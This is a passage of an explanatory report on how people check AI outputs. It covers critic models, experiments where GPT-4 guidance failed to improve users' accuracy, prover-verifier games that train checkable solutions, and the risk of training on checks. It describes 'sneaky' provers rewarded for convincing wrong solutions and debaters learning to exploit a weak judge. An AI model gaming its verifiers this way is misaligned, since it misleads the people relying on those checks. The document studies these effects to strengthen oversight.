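A *critic* is an AI model that points out possible flaws in an output. It can help a chooser catch errors because checking a specific criticism is easier than searching for an unknown mistake. A programmer who would never have noticed a timing error may be able to confirm it once a critic identifies the two conflicting lines. Critics can also raise false alarms and miss errors, especially if they share the blind spots of the model that wrote the output. Khan and colleagues found that arguments revised in response to AI criticism were less persuasive than the best of many drafts, which they take as a sign that useful criticism is hard to generate.

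Recchia and colleagues tested a related kind of help, a list of questions to guide research, on 106 British freelancers. The participants answered difficult two-choice questions about surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and the invented language Lojban. For each one, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received six guiding questions written by GPT-4.

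GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants were right on 74% without the guidance and 73% with it, so after twenty minutes of research per question they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. Research helped a little, since people moved less towards the model's answer when it was wrong than when it was right. But on average, research still made them more confident in the wrong answers.

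Participants' comments suggest why. Many searched for something that contradicted the model, found nothing, and concluded that the model was right. The less likely a search is to expose errors, the weaker that inference is. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and a user's search would expose 90% of its errors without casting doubt on correct answers. If the user finds no problem, the chance that the answer is right rises to 97%. If the search would expose only 20% of the errors, the chance rises only to 79%. A beginner who reads about surgery for 20 minutes may be closer to the second case but feel as confident as in the first.

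GPT-4's guidance on checking its answers did little to improve the search. When GPT-4 had answered a question wrongly, specialists judged that only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. A person who follows a model's advice on how to check its answers may therefore miss its mistakes.

Talking to the model doesn't reliably expose its errors either. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, GPT-3.5 alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who could chat with it as much as they liked got 69% right. Those who also saw short AI arguments for both answers got 73%, not significantly different from the model's own score.

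Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people and a model together had outperformed either alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants did best when they did not consult the model, and did worse as conversations grew longer. This may be partly because people talk longer about harder questions, but it is also consistent with people answering when they know and otherwise deferring to the model. That strategy raises accuracy without catching any errors on questions the person doesn't understand.

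People rely too much on help when it makes them more confident in a wrong answer but no better at recognising one. A company can test for this by comparing its users' accuracy with what it would be if they accepted every answer, and by measuring how many wrong answers they still accept.

### Making the outputs easier to check

Developers can also change what reaches the user, for example by rewarding answers that an automatic check finds correct. In Wen and colleagues' control experiment, this raised the false positive rate much less than a reward that imitated human approval. But rewarding correct final answers does nothing to keep the reasoning readable.

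Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured this problem at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a model on grade-school mathematics, rewarding it only for correct final answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. Their performance declined most on problems the model often got wrong, where human checks matter most.

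Kirchner and colleagues then trained the model to write solutions that are easy to check. Their method, a prover-verifier game, repeats two steps:

1. A small model, the *verifier*, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. A much larger model, the *prover*, learns to play two roles. In the helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In the sneaky role it earns reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

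In the next round, the verifier also trains on the latest sneaky solutions and becomes harder to fool. Unlike ordinary RLHF, this training penalizes convincing wrong solutions in the helpful role, much as an agreement penalty removes the reward for flattery.

Over several rounds, contractors with the same 45-second limit became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful solutions. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and considerably more of them were correct. The sneaky solutions became harder to judge, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The qualities that help a small model check a solution thus seem to help a hurried person too, at least in simple mathematics.

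The model trained with the game solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the model trained only on correct answers. Training became unstable when the verifier was very small. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become more robust and the solutions remained hard to read.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid most of the loss in accuracy by training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a checkable form without changing its answer. The solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to judge. Users would also read the rewritten explanation instead of the reasoning that produced the answer, so the rewriting could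 hide a flaw in that reasoning.

Both versions require problems with known answers, so they suit mathematics much better than advice. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write more checkable answers in other subjects, but they used only one dataset.

### Keeping some checks out of training

Developers have an obvious reason to train a model on a check that works, but the training can teach the model to get past the check. Kirchner and colleagues showed this by rewarding a prover for convincing a verifier, whether or not its solutions were correct. They continued each round until fewer than 20% of the solutions were correct, then retrained the verifier on the results. In later rounds the prover generally needed more steps to find errors that the verifier accepted, and some larger verifiers eventually withstood the full 8,000 steps.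 In a flawed pilot study, however, human judges became no better at judging the solutions. Carro and colleagues cite a similar case in which debaters trained against a weak AI judge improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

In the earlier example, convincing errors earn slightly more than correct answers (1.2 against 1). Suppose a new check, such as a set of unusual tests, would catch 80% of the convincing errors. Developers can give the check only to users, or they can also add it to the training reward so that any error it catches earns 0.

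| After training | Check kept out of the reward | Check added to the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 88% |
| Convincing errors | 19% | 6% |
| Share of convincing errors that the check catches | 80% | 27% |
| Convincing errors that pass the check | 3.8% | 4.4% |

Adding the check to the reward makes the model much better, but it also makes the check far less useful to the person choosing among outputs, because most of the convincing errors that remain are of the kind it never catches. When users apply the check themselves, a slightly larger number of convincing errors reaches them if the developers have trained on it than if they haven't. A company that still quoted the original 80% would badly overstate the protection the check gives.

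Developers should train on some checks and hold back others that differ in kind. If they randomly divide one set of easy tests, both halves will miss the same errors. They should also limit how often they use a reserved check to decide which version of a model to release. Picking the best of eight versions by their scores on a check is a weak form of best-of-N selection, and repeating it strengthens the selection.

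Users' checks can enter training without their knowledge. When Cursor rewards its coding agent for edits that stay in the codebase, the programmer's later review becomes part of the training signal. This should improve the agent, but the remaining errors will increasingly be ones that programmers miss even on later review.

### What each measure costs

The measures differ greatly in how well researchers have tested them on people and in who has to pay for them:

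| Measure | Evidence from people | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the outcome | Strong in one shopping study, with simulated feedback in training | A delay, and a choice that the user can undo |
| Expert review | Maintainers rejected about half of the test-passing patches, but psychiatrists often disagreed | A professional's time |
| AI debate | Better than a single adviser who is wrong half the time, but not shown to beat trusting a strong model | About 11 minutes per claim in the study by Rahman and colleagues |
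| AI guidance for research | No gain in accuracy | About 20 minutes per question |
| Solutions trained to be checkable | Better judgements within 45 seconds, in simple mathematics | Known answers for training, and lower accuracy or a second model |

Training models to produce checkable solutions requires the least effort from users, but only developers can do it. For users, testing a reversible result is usually the best use of a few minutes. A programmer can try an empty list, a very large number or two simultaneous requests, as well as the ordinary inputs that Wen and colleagues' evaluators relied on. A shopper can check the one feature that matters on the manufacturer's page instead of asking the assistant again.

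If nothing can be tested quickly, a user can ask a second assistant from another company the same question without showing it the first answer. Disagreement is a good reason to look further, but agreement is weaker evidence because programs written by different models often contain the same mistake. The user can also ask for the best case against the answer and check its most specific claim. This borrows the useful part of a debate, but none of these studies tested so short a version.

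People tend to trust research on an unfamiliar subject more than they should. For an important decision about surgery or a contract, it is better to spend a few minutes finding a qualified person than looking for reasons to believe the model. For a personal dispute, the most useful check may be a friend who has also heard the other side, which neither the model nor its raters heard.
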